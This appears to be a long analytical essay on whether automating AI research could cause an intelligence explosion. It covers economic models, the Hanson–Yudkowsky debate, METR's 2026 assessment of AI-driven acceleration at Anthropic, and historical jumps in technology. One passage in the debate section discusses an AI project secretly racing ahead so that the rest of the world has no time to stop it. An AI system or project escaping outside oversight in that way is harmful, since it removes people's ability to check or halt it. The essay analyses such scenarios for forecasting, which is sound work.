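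There may still be no single moment when the threshold is crossed. If a company halved the share of research still done by people every year, from 20 per cent to 10, 5 and 2.5, its greatest possible speed-up would double every year, and no year would stand out. People whose tasks are automated can also move to the remaining tasks, which lets the company run more projects at once but doesn't shorten any single chain of tasks.

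### Judgement, data and bigger models

Deciding what to work on is the task that appears most often on lists of what AI can't yet do. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, Dean Ball describes how a good human researcher has an insight, refines it for months, wins over colleagues and persuades managers to allocate computing power to it. He writes that models often fail altogether at generating interesting hypotheses. But he doubts that they need to succeed, since human researchers with many automated juniors could test far more of their own ideas. He finds it harder to see how AI would automate the office politics that decide which projects get computing power.

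If AI systems did the work of many junior researchers while people still chose which experiments to run, research could become much faster, but the time people need to choose would eventually limit its speed. That limit would be high if choosing well takes little time, or if running many cheap experiments can replace choosing well.

A shortage of data could also slow research. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, such as filtering out poor text or paying experts to write training examples. Filtering gives a gain only once. AI can probably help write examples and build practice environments for models, but it can't speed up the collection of data that has to come from the physical world. Ball gives the example of a robot that needs recordings of people doing manual work. Other researchers think most new algorithms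 get more out of the same data. If so, a shortage of data would matter less.

New algorithms may also need bigger models to be of much use. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that progress in algorithms for the main stage of training had cut the computation needed by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models, but by only 1.5 for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which a model's capability equals its training computation multiplied by either the quality of its algorithms or the training computation, whichever is smaller. With training computation fixed at 10, raising algorithm quality from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. In such a case, AI researchers could keep discovering better algorithms that no existing data centre was large enough to exploit.

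Cunningham and colleagues also mention a more hopeful reading of Gundlach's result. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building ever larger models and had little reason to look for any other kind. If computing power stopped growing, they would have a reason to look, though we can't tell from the historical record what they would find.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

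An AI company could have a million AI researchers and still not have enough chips to test their ideas. Whether this would stop an intelligence explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is 2 and computing becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to labour, a company will use roughly 20 per cent more computing per researcher. Economists call the two inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above 1, and researchers who are short of chips could then design experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and extra researchers soon lack the chips to test their ideas.

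Whitfill and Wu work out what an explosion would require if only software improves and the supply of chips stays fixed. In the terms of the Jones equation, where β is how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ is how much extra labour speeds up discovery:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for a software-only explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β |
| Exactly 1 | λ multiplied by labour's share of research is greater than β |
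| Below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

If ideas got easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers would be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. An elasticity below 1 therefore nearly rules out a software-only explosion.

It does not rule out a large speed-up, however. In their equation, unlimited labour can raise research effort only up to some ceiling when the elasticity is below 1, but the ceiling can be very high. If labour and computing start out as equally important, these are the limits:

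| Elasticity of substitution | Most that unlimited AI labour can multiply research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no gain) |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 512 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same result as Amdahl's law when half the work is thinking and half is waiting for experiments. At 0.9, the ceiling is so high that something else would probably stop progress first.

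To estimate the real figure, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared changes in the price of labour relative to computing with changes in how much computing the companies used per employee. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. They estimate an elasticity of 2.58, which means computing and researchers are strong substitutes.

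Their second calculation gives the opposite answer. Researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and such tests get more expensive as models grow. So Whitfill and Wu replaced computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, which is its research computing divided by the computing it uses for training. The cost of each experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of experiments also increases.

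The data are too weak to settle which calculation is right. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and websites where employees report their pay. Nobody had published figures on research computing for each company and year, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year.

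That assumption is especially damaging to the second estimate. If research computing is always a third of training computing, every company can always run the same number of near-frontier experiments, so the data contain no variation in the input whose effect the calculation is meant to measure. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. A wrong ratio would matter little if it had stayed constant, but there is no reason to think it did.

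The first estimate is also less secure than it looks. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it from 2.58 to 1.49, with a margin of error that includes values below 1. Calculating the price of computing differently gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, where the condition for a software-only explosion is far harder to meet. Going by the ceilings, a value of 0.89 would still allow AI labour to multiply research effort more than a hundredfold.

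A shortage of chips would slow AI research less if AI got better at learning from small experiments. If a company can predict how a full-sized model will behave from a test a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many tests with the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind makes research faster without changing the conditions for an explosion. An advantage that kept growing as AI improved would keep easing the bottleneck. More efficient training algorithms don't help in the same way, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and full-sized models by the same proportion.

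### Loops that need more than one company

These calculations hold computing power fixed, but more capable AI also earns money that can buy more chips. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, 2026) gives a general condition for when acceleration sustains itself among several technologies and inputs that speed one another up. Each entry in a table of elasticities gives the effect of one input on the growth of another. The table's dominant eigenvalue, a single number calculated from all the entries, measures how strongly the whole system amplifies its own growth. Acceleration sustains itself if this number is above 1.

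For AI, Cunningham and colleagues reduce the condition for acceleration to three contributions that must total more than 1. The first comes from AI improving algorithms, and equals the strength of the new path divided by the old loop's shortfall from 1. If the new path is 0.35 and the old loop is 0.5, this contribution is 0.35/(1 − 0.5) = 0.7. The second comes from revenue spent on training computation and data, and the third from revenue spent on experiments and running AI researchers. If these contribute 0.25 and 0.15, the total is 1.1, so software and investment together would accelerate, although software alone would fade.

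Such an acceleration would be slower than one in software alone, because companies have to build data centres and chip factories. It would also be easier to see coming.

A self-improvement loop can also run through more than one company. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics. The number compares how much an improvement raises future research productivity with how much harder it makes the next improvement to find. When it is above 1, a small gain grows from one round of development to the next. Only part of the potential gain counts, because some of what AI produces fails its tests or never gets into the next model. If that part fell from 50% to 30% because people couldn't check AI's work quickly enough, a reproduction number of 1.5 would fall to 0.9.

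In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that a loop is amplifying itself, and a loop can cross the threshold before progress visibly speeds up. Ord's generation time also limits this loop, because a small gain can grow by at most a factor of the reproduction number in each round, however fast the research is.

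A group of companies can have a reproduction number above 1 even if each company's own is below it. Suppose that an improvement at one laboratory leads to further improvements worth 70 per cent as much at the same laboratory and 40 per cent as much at a rival, which reads its papers, hires its staff or uses its software. The rival's improvements spread in the same way. Starting with a gain of 1 at laboratory A:

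| Round | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Both | A on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 | 0.34 |

In Burtsev's model, each laboratory's internal loop is fading, and anyone who examined only that laboratory's research would see this. But the two laboratories together grow by 10 per cent a round. Burtsev doesn't estimate how much real companies gain from one another, so the model shows only that an acceleration across the industry is possible, not that it is happening.

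### Does an AI that improves itself differ from an economy that improves its tools?

Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of their 2008 debate on whether recursive self-improvement in AI is new in kind. Yudkowsky objected to the claim that humanity was already going through an intelligence explosion. He argued that farming fed more professional inventors and science taught them better methods of discovery, but neither changed how their brains worked. He imagined asking an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI uses that kind of algorithm, it can install the new version and use it for all its later work, including its next attempt to improve itself.

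Hanson did not find this persuasive as an argument about speed. In a growing economy, dozens of factors improve together and many speed one another up, yet the economy as a whole usually grows at a steady exponential rate. Anyone can pick two factors that help each other, leave out diminishing returns, and get an equation that goes to infinity. Hanson wanted evidence that this loop was much stronger than everything working against it.

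Yudkowsky argued partly from the obvious flaws in human thinking. He thought scientists spend so much time on false leads, silly ideas and ordinary life that removing the waste would speed up the thinking part of research at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that noticing that a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't mean you know how to make a car. Yudkowsky also argued from human evolution that better minds had not become harder and harder to find.

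Both men have a point. Yudkowsky is right that rewriting the mind that does the research creates a path that farming and science lacked. But that path could be weak or strong, and its novelty doesn't show that the total will exceed 1. The AI systems of 2026 also fall between Yudkowsky's two cases. Language models help write the code, choose the data and run the experiments that produce a separate successor. They do not read their own weights and rewrite them with full understanding, as he imagined. Their improvement depends on the same slow training runs and tests that human researchers use, so it looks more like Hanson's economy, though with a workforce that grows much faster.

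They disagreed even more about where the gains would go. Hanson later described the "local" explosion he doubts, in which a small team with one AI system and resources "tiny on a global scale" finds a big innovation in the system's design and quickly pulls ahead (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). He compared this to expecting somebody to discover a deep theory of cities and use it to build a city that makes New York obsolete. Cities work well because people have got many details right, and he thought minds were similar. In a 2011 public debate, he had argued that Edinburgh was among the first places to industrialise but did not take over the world, because it needed to trade with other places and they could copy it.

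Yudkowsky answered that AI projects wrote most of their own code and used little of what rival systems had learned, rather than trading with one another as countries do. He compared them to species, whose members share genes only with one another. He expected a project to need only a small group of programmers and the data it could find online.

Fifteen years later, the first part of that comparison holds up poorly. AI companies build on one another's published methods, recruit from the same pool of researchers, and can train models on the answers of other companies' models. They also depend on a worldwide chip industry that no small team could replace. But Ball expects the automation of AI research to happen "almost entirely behind closed doors". As AI does more of the research inside a company, less of what it finds will leave with departing staff or appear in papers. Gains may therefore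 spread less than they did when people made all the discoveries, even if a takeover from a basement remains far-fetched.

Speed also matters because rivals need time to copy. Yudkowsky first wrote of an explosion lasting weeks or hours, but later in the debate said one lasting two years would still support his argument. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the rest of the world would have another year to stop it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep a secret for two years.

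### A faster car, or one that flies

Ball uses a car analogy to describe two ways automated research could turn out. In the first, which Ball calls "AI as a normal exponentially self-improving technology", a bystander sees a Bugatti pass at 200 miles an hour, and later another at 300. The difference is enormous to anyone inside, but the bystander may not notice it. In the second, the later Bugatti has taught itself to fly, has cut its own price by 99 per cent, and is working on travelling underwater. People can explain how it flies only because the car has told them.

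Ball doesn't say which is more likely, but offers a thought experiment about a company with 1,000 research staff, of whom 800 look for efficiency gains within current methods and 200 look for new methods. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described the efficiency gains that human researchers achieve at a single company, which Ball puts at about 400 per cent a year. If the 800 grew to 8,000, the figure might rise to 4,000 per cent, though Ball thinks this unlikely. It might only double, or it might rise to just 480 per cent because people had already been finding most of the gains worth having.

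AI that does only the work of the 800 would give us the faster car, perhaps only briefly. Burtsev models a set of research methods that can raise capability only up to a limit. Improvements get harder to find as capability approaches that limit. If AI's contribution to research stays constant and the reproduction number starts at 3, it falls to 1.5 halfway from today's capability to the limit and to 1 at two thirds of the way, then keeps falling. If someone discovered a method at that two-thirds point that doubled the distance from today's capability to the limit, the reproduction number would jump from 1 to 4. How long an acceleration lasts may therefore depend less on automating the work of the 800 than on whether AI can do the work of the 200, which Ball finds is the work AI does worst.

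## How strong the loop is in 2026

How much AI speeds up AI research depends on what happens inside a few companies, where outsiders can rarely look. The fullest public account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after eleven weeks of work at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. It held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

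### Twice the old pace, on one index

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The method jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so two models can get comparable scores without taking all the same tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To detect acceleration, analysts fit two straight lines that meet at a bend and divide the second slope by the first. A ratio of 1 means the pace has not changed.

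METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and that month. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

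At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as would previously have taken nearly two. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later acceleration look too large. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would make the comparison with them misleading. The index covers well-specified tasks, and many of its benchmarks are becoming too easy to show differences between the best models.

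METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, although other factors probably influenced the first months. If so, AI supplied 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would now be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace, so AI would be multiplying that pace by about 1.6.

Readers can't check that 80 per cent. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers, which is plausible, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's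 models for the work. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions could affect METR's future access.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a confidential version, which stated this with less certainty, and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The measurement is too noisy to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

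### What Anthropic's own figures count

Anthropic publishes several other measures of how much AI contributes to its research, but none of them measures research progress itself. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This share could reach 100 per cent without research getting any faster, if people spent the time they saved on checking the code. It also could not show any improvement after reaching 100 per cent.

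The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. People also take on less valuable work when code is easier to produce. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes were worth less to Anthropic than four years of that engineer's usual work.

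Even so, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that eight times as much code implies that coding agents have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers achieve. For example, if code has a weight of one third in a researcher's output and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code would double output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and no wordier. Others at METR disagree with the modelling.

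Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as they would have without AI. The question excluded projects they would not have worked on without AI. But people are poor judges of their own speed, and Anthropic expects the true figure to have been somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed a different staff survey, in the company's February risk report, and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions rarely get well-calibrated answers.

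Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, explains that a literal fourfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI altogether in return for staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Greenblatt considered that very unlikely.

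Anthropic also tests each new model by giving it a program that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The test measures skill at a common research task, but a program that can be made 52 times as fast must have been very inefficient to begin with. Engineers have already tuned the code that trains the largest models, so the gains still available there are much smaller. AlphaEvolve, for example, cut Gemini's total training time by only 1 per cent.

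A randomised experiment avoids some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could inflate the result by switching to easier or less useful work. The speed-up is relative to using Opus 4.6, not to working without AI, so the total benefit of AI would be larger if Opus 4.6 already helped. The experiment was a small pilot, and it used a task that a computer can score, which is the kind that suits AI best.

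Choosing what to try next is closer to the kind of judgement at which AI has been weakest. Anthropic's researchers collected 129 moments when a colleague working with Claude took an unhelpful detour. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, shown how the session turned out, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the person did. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51 per cent of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points.

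The comparison favours the models, since Anthropic picked moments when a person had chosen badly. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative than either figure alone, because every model faced the same moments. The test could also understate AI's usefulness, because a company with enough chips can try several of a model's suggestions at once and needs only one of them to be good.

In September, Anthropic began to measure how much of its research Claude leads, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reported the headline figure of 26 per cent. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that "leading" means Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. It reports that the share rose from below 1 per cent in February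 to 26 per cent in August, and that Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

The company built this measure from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records from July, and Claude graded how automated each kind of task was. Claude may overestimate its own contribution, and a count of tasks doesn't show which ones matter most. In one week of July, AI-driven research used about 12 per cent of the company's research computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The two figures cover different periods and may define AI's role differently, but they suggest that people still directed most of the experiments that needed the most computing.

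### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from METR's result that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra first separates algorithms from training computation. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For the total to double to four units while training computation still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three, triple their earlier rate. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds of the total, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

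The second step treats researchers and experiments as separate inputs. If both matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays on its old trend, research labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra estimates roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

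A tenfold uplift in this sense works as if everyone at Anthropic had ten working days for each day that passed outside, which is different from having ten times as many researchers. Cotra doubts that the company could have achieved as much however many people it hired.

Squaring makes the answer very sensitive to its starting point. The table applies the first two steps to both of METR's benchmark results, assuming that algorithms previously supplied half of progress and account for all of the acceleration. The last column also assumes that the company increases its research computing above the old trend by the same factor as labour.

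| Overall pace | Algorithmic progress | Labour needed, research computing on trend | Labour needed, research computing raised equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The tenfold figure is therefore less certain than the broader conclusion that researchers are far more productive. The agreement with staff reports adds little support, because self-reports of a twelvefold gain have the same problems as self-reports of a fourfold gain.

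Cotra's "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year if faster researchers produce better models, which speed up the researchers further. Others who extend the trends get somewhat later dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's automation data and found that research could be close to fully automated by the end of 2027.

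All these forecasts depend on the doubling being the start of a process that continues. The data so far would look much the same if AI had given research a large boost that was about to level off. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts in favour of Cotra's forecast, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding as well.

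### Other reasons for the pace to double

The doubling has a precedent that coding agents can't explain. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around when companies began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's running page of comments, points out that this acceleration came from OpenAI's models. The scores of Anthropic's models accelerated by about the same amount, but not until late 2025.

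Each company thus sped up once, by a factor of about two, and the industry's leading edge is not moving four times as fast as it did originally. Anthropic may just have been late to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning. METR allows for other causes in late 2025 but thinks AI is the main reason the pace is still high. However, OpenAI's pace also stayed high after its own speedup, well before agents could do much research, so a year of faster progress at Anthropic is weak evidence that AI is behind it. Any evidence METR has for preferring AI as the explanation is in the redacted part.

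The shape of the acceleration is uncertain too. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a sudden jump with the Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier slope, fits the data quite well. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the public models alone could even fit a single jump at Mythos with no change of slope. Adding the unreleased models rules that out and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay suspects that some of the unreleased models are the same underlying model at different stages of training. If so, the graph contains fewer independent observations than it appears to.

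A third doubt is that some of the acceleration may come from research computing, which is separate from the training computation that METR ruled out. A company whose researchers have many more ideas to test has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45. If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the proportional gain, and 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent is about 44 per cent.

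On this view, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.5 times its old pace without AI's extra research labour, rather than 1.2 times. Whether that weakens the case for a feedback loop depends on which loop is meant. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them more useful, AI still caused the purchase. But this kind of loop needs outside money and hardware, so it isn't evidence either way on whether software could keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips.

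The same doubt applies to what the acceleration can show about bottlenecks. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that, because only labour had sped up, a doubled pace rules out the most pessimistic models, in which extra labour is almost useless without extra experiments. That argument fails if research computing sped up too. Davidson also thinks that computing could still become a bottleneck later.

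### Nine per cent against fifteen

A faster pace doesn't by itself show that the loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration. In September, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether it is. They calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI capability, makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From the gains that engineers report, they roughly estimate that the increase has been 9 per cent a point since coding agents appeared, and they say the figure has been rising.

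The threshold can be understood as the growth in researchers and chips that AI would have to replace. AI companies have kept progress going by adding both every year. If they stopped, better models would have to raise research productivity enough to make up for the lost growth.

Suppose that models gain 15 points a year, about half of the 29-point annual trend that dprkay gives for METR's graph. Suppose also that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, and that training computation grows 3.3-fold, as the total supply of AI chips has done. With continuous compounding, these annual growth rates are 110, 110 and 119 per cent. Algorithms then supply 48 per cent of the gain in capability (110/(110 + 119)), or 7.2 points a year. If all outside inputs were frozen, research effort would keep growing at 110 per cent a year only if each of those 7.2 points raised it by about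 15 per cent.

The inputs to this sum are very uncertain. Estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected put the growth in algorithmic efficiency anywhere from threefold to tenfold a year, and the growth in staff at leading companies at two- to threefold. Using the same method:

| Algorithmic efficiency, yearly growth | Research effort, yearly growth | Gain in productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
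| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 11% |
| 3-fold | 2-fold | 10% |
| 10-fold | 2-fold | 7% |

In the last row, a return of 9 per cent would be enough. That row is somewhat implausible, because research effort includes computing power for experiments, which has probably grown faster than twofold. But the threshold could easily be several points below 15 per cent.

The 9 per cent is just as uncertain, because it depends on self-reported productivity. Over a rise of 16 points, a return of 9 per cent compounds to a fourfold gain. Other gains over the same 16 points would give different answers:

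| Total gain in research productivity | Gain per point |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4% |
| 4-fold | 9% |
| 10-fold | 15% |

Research as a whole gains less than the fourfold gain for researchers, because it also depends on experiments. If experiments matter as much as labour and don't speed up, research becomes only twice as productive, and the return falls from 9 per cent to 4. Cotra's tenfold uplift would still leave the loop below the threshold. Anthropic's models have gained nearly 30 points in the past year alone, and a tenfold gain spread over 32 points is only 7.5 per cent a point. Allowing for experiments would lower that further.

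An average can also hide a recent change. If the return had climbed evenly from 3 per cent to 15, it would average 9, but the latest models would already be at the threshold. So the comparison doesn't show that the loop is safely below the threshold. Both numbers are rough, and they are close enough that better data could reverse their order.

METR's assessment, which came out after this calculation, changed Davidson's view of some links in the loop more than others. He now thinks better models add much more research labour than he had believed. He is only slightly more confident that extra labour speeds up research without extra computing, or that extra research effort improves models. He thinks the evidence for an intelligence explosion is stronger than before, but that it still "could go either way". He is much more confident that full automation is closer, and expects it to make progress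 two or three times as fast even if the loop then fades.

### Which kind of break the data can detect

The growth rate of AI capability on well-specified tasks has probably risen, most clearly at Anthropic. Even the estimate that includes all developers is well above 1, though some alternative analyses come close to finding no change. None of these data measure growth in the wider economy, where Karpathy looks for a break.

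Anthropic's automation figures are the best available warning that AI research may stop needing people. They show rapid change since February, but also that the research still needed people in August. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". The index could keep rising for some time without settling whether people are still needed, because Claude could lead every task while people still chose the tasks and caught errors that would have ruined the results.

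Jumps are harder to identify on a graph with so few models. The scores fit reasonably well with either a sudden gain with Mythos followed by a moderately steeper slope, or a steeper slope throughout. More frequent scores from unreleased models would help distinguish between these explanations, provided the models were independent of one another.

Anthropic's code figures would be enough to establish that a feedback loop exists, and hardly anyone disputes it. It is harder to tell whether the loop can sustain its own acceleration, because Anthropic's hiring, research computing and AI assistance have all been growing at once and their effects are difficult to separate. The evidence would be clearer if the company's supply of chips stopped growing and its models still improved faster every year.

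## How rare jumps in technology have been, and what that does to a forecast

Forecasters can't yet tell from a graph of recent AI progress whether to expect jumps, because the scores of Anthropic's models fit a sudden gain followed by a somewhat steeper slope about as well as they fit a steeper slope throughout. One alternative is to start from how often other technologies have jumped, an expectation called a continuity prior. To build one, a forecaster picks a set of past technologies, measures how far each advance departed from its earlier trend, and counts the large departures. The count gives a probability, which the forecaster can then raise or lower based on evidence about AI.

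### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, spent about five years on such a count. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results. According to the group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, it used Facebook, Quora, image searches for steep graphs and a bounty offered to readers to collect around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. For each one, the group looked for historical data on something the technology should have affected, such as the pounds of cotton a worker could clean in a day. It ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

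The size of a jump is the number of years by which it came early. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so it came 95 years early. The researchers recorded every jump of more than ten years and classed those of more than a hundred as large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation of it would have reached the new point.

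According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, 20 of the 38 trends contained at least one jump of more than ten years. There were 88 such jumps in all, from 63 events. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust:

| Year | Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
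| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans | More than 100 |
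| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | A ceramic superconductor | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Four of the ten jumps concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic, where a new kind of transport could not compete until it had enough range. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour. If it could have reached Europe at that speed, it would have been only about six years of progress ahead of the ships. Aeroplanes got faster for sixteen years before one could cross the ocean without stopping, and that one was about four times as fast as the best liner. Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern. Grace points out that anyone watching rockets improve faster than aeroplanes could have predicted the jump.

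Other jumps came from unusual effort or demand. The German army seems to have wanted the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians, and accepted poor accuracy and a small shell in return for very long range. Nuclear weapons drew on newly discovered physics, needed a critical mass of material to work at all, and cost the United States about $23 billion in 2018 prices.

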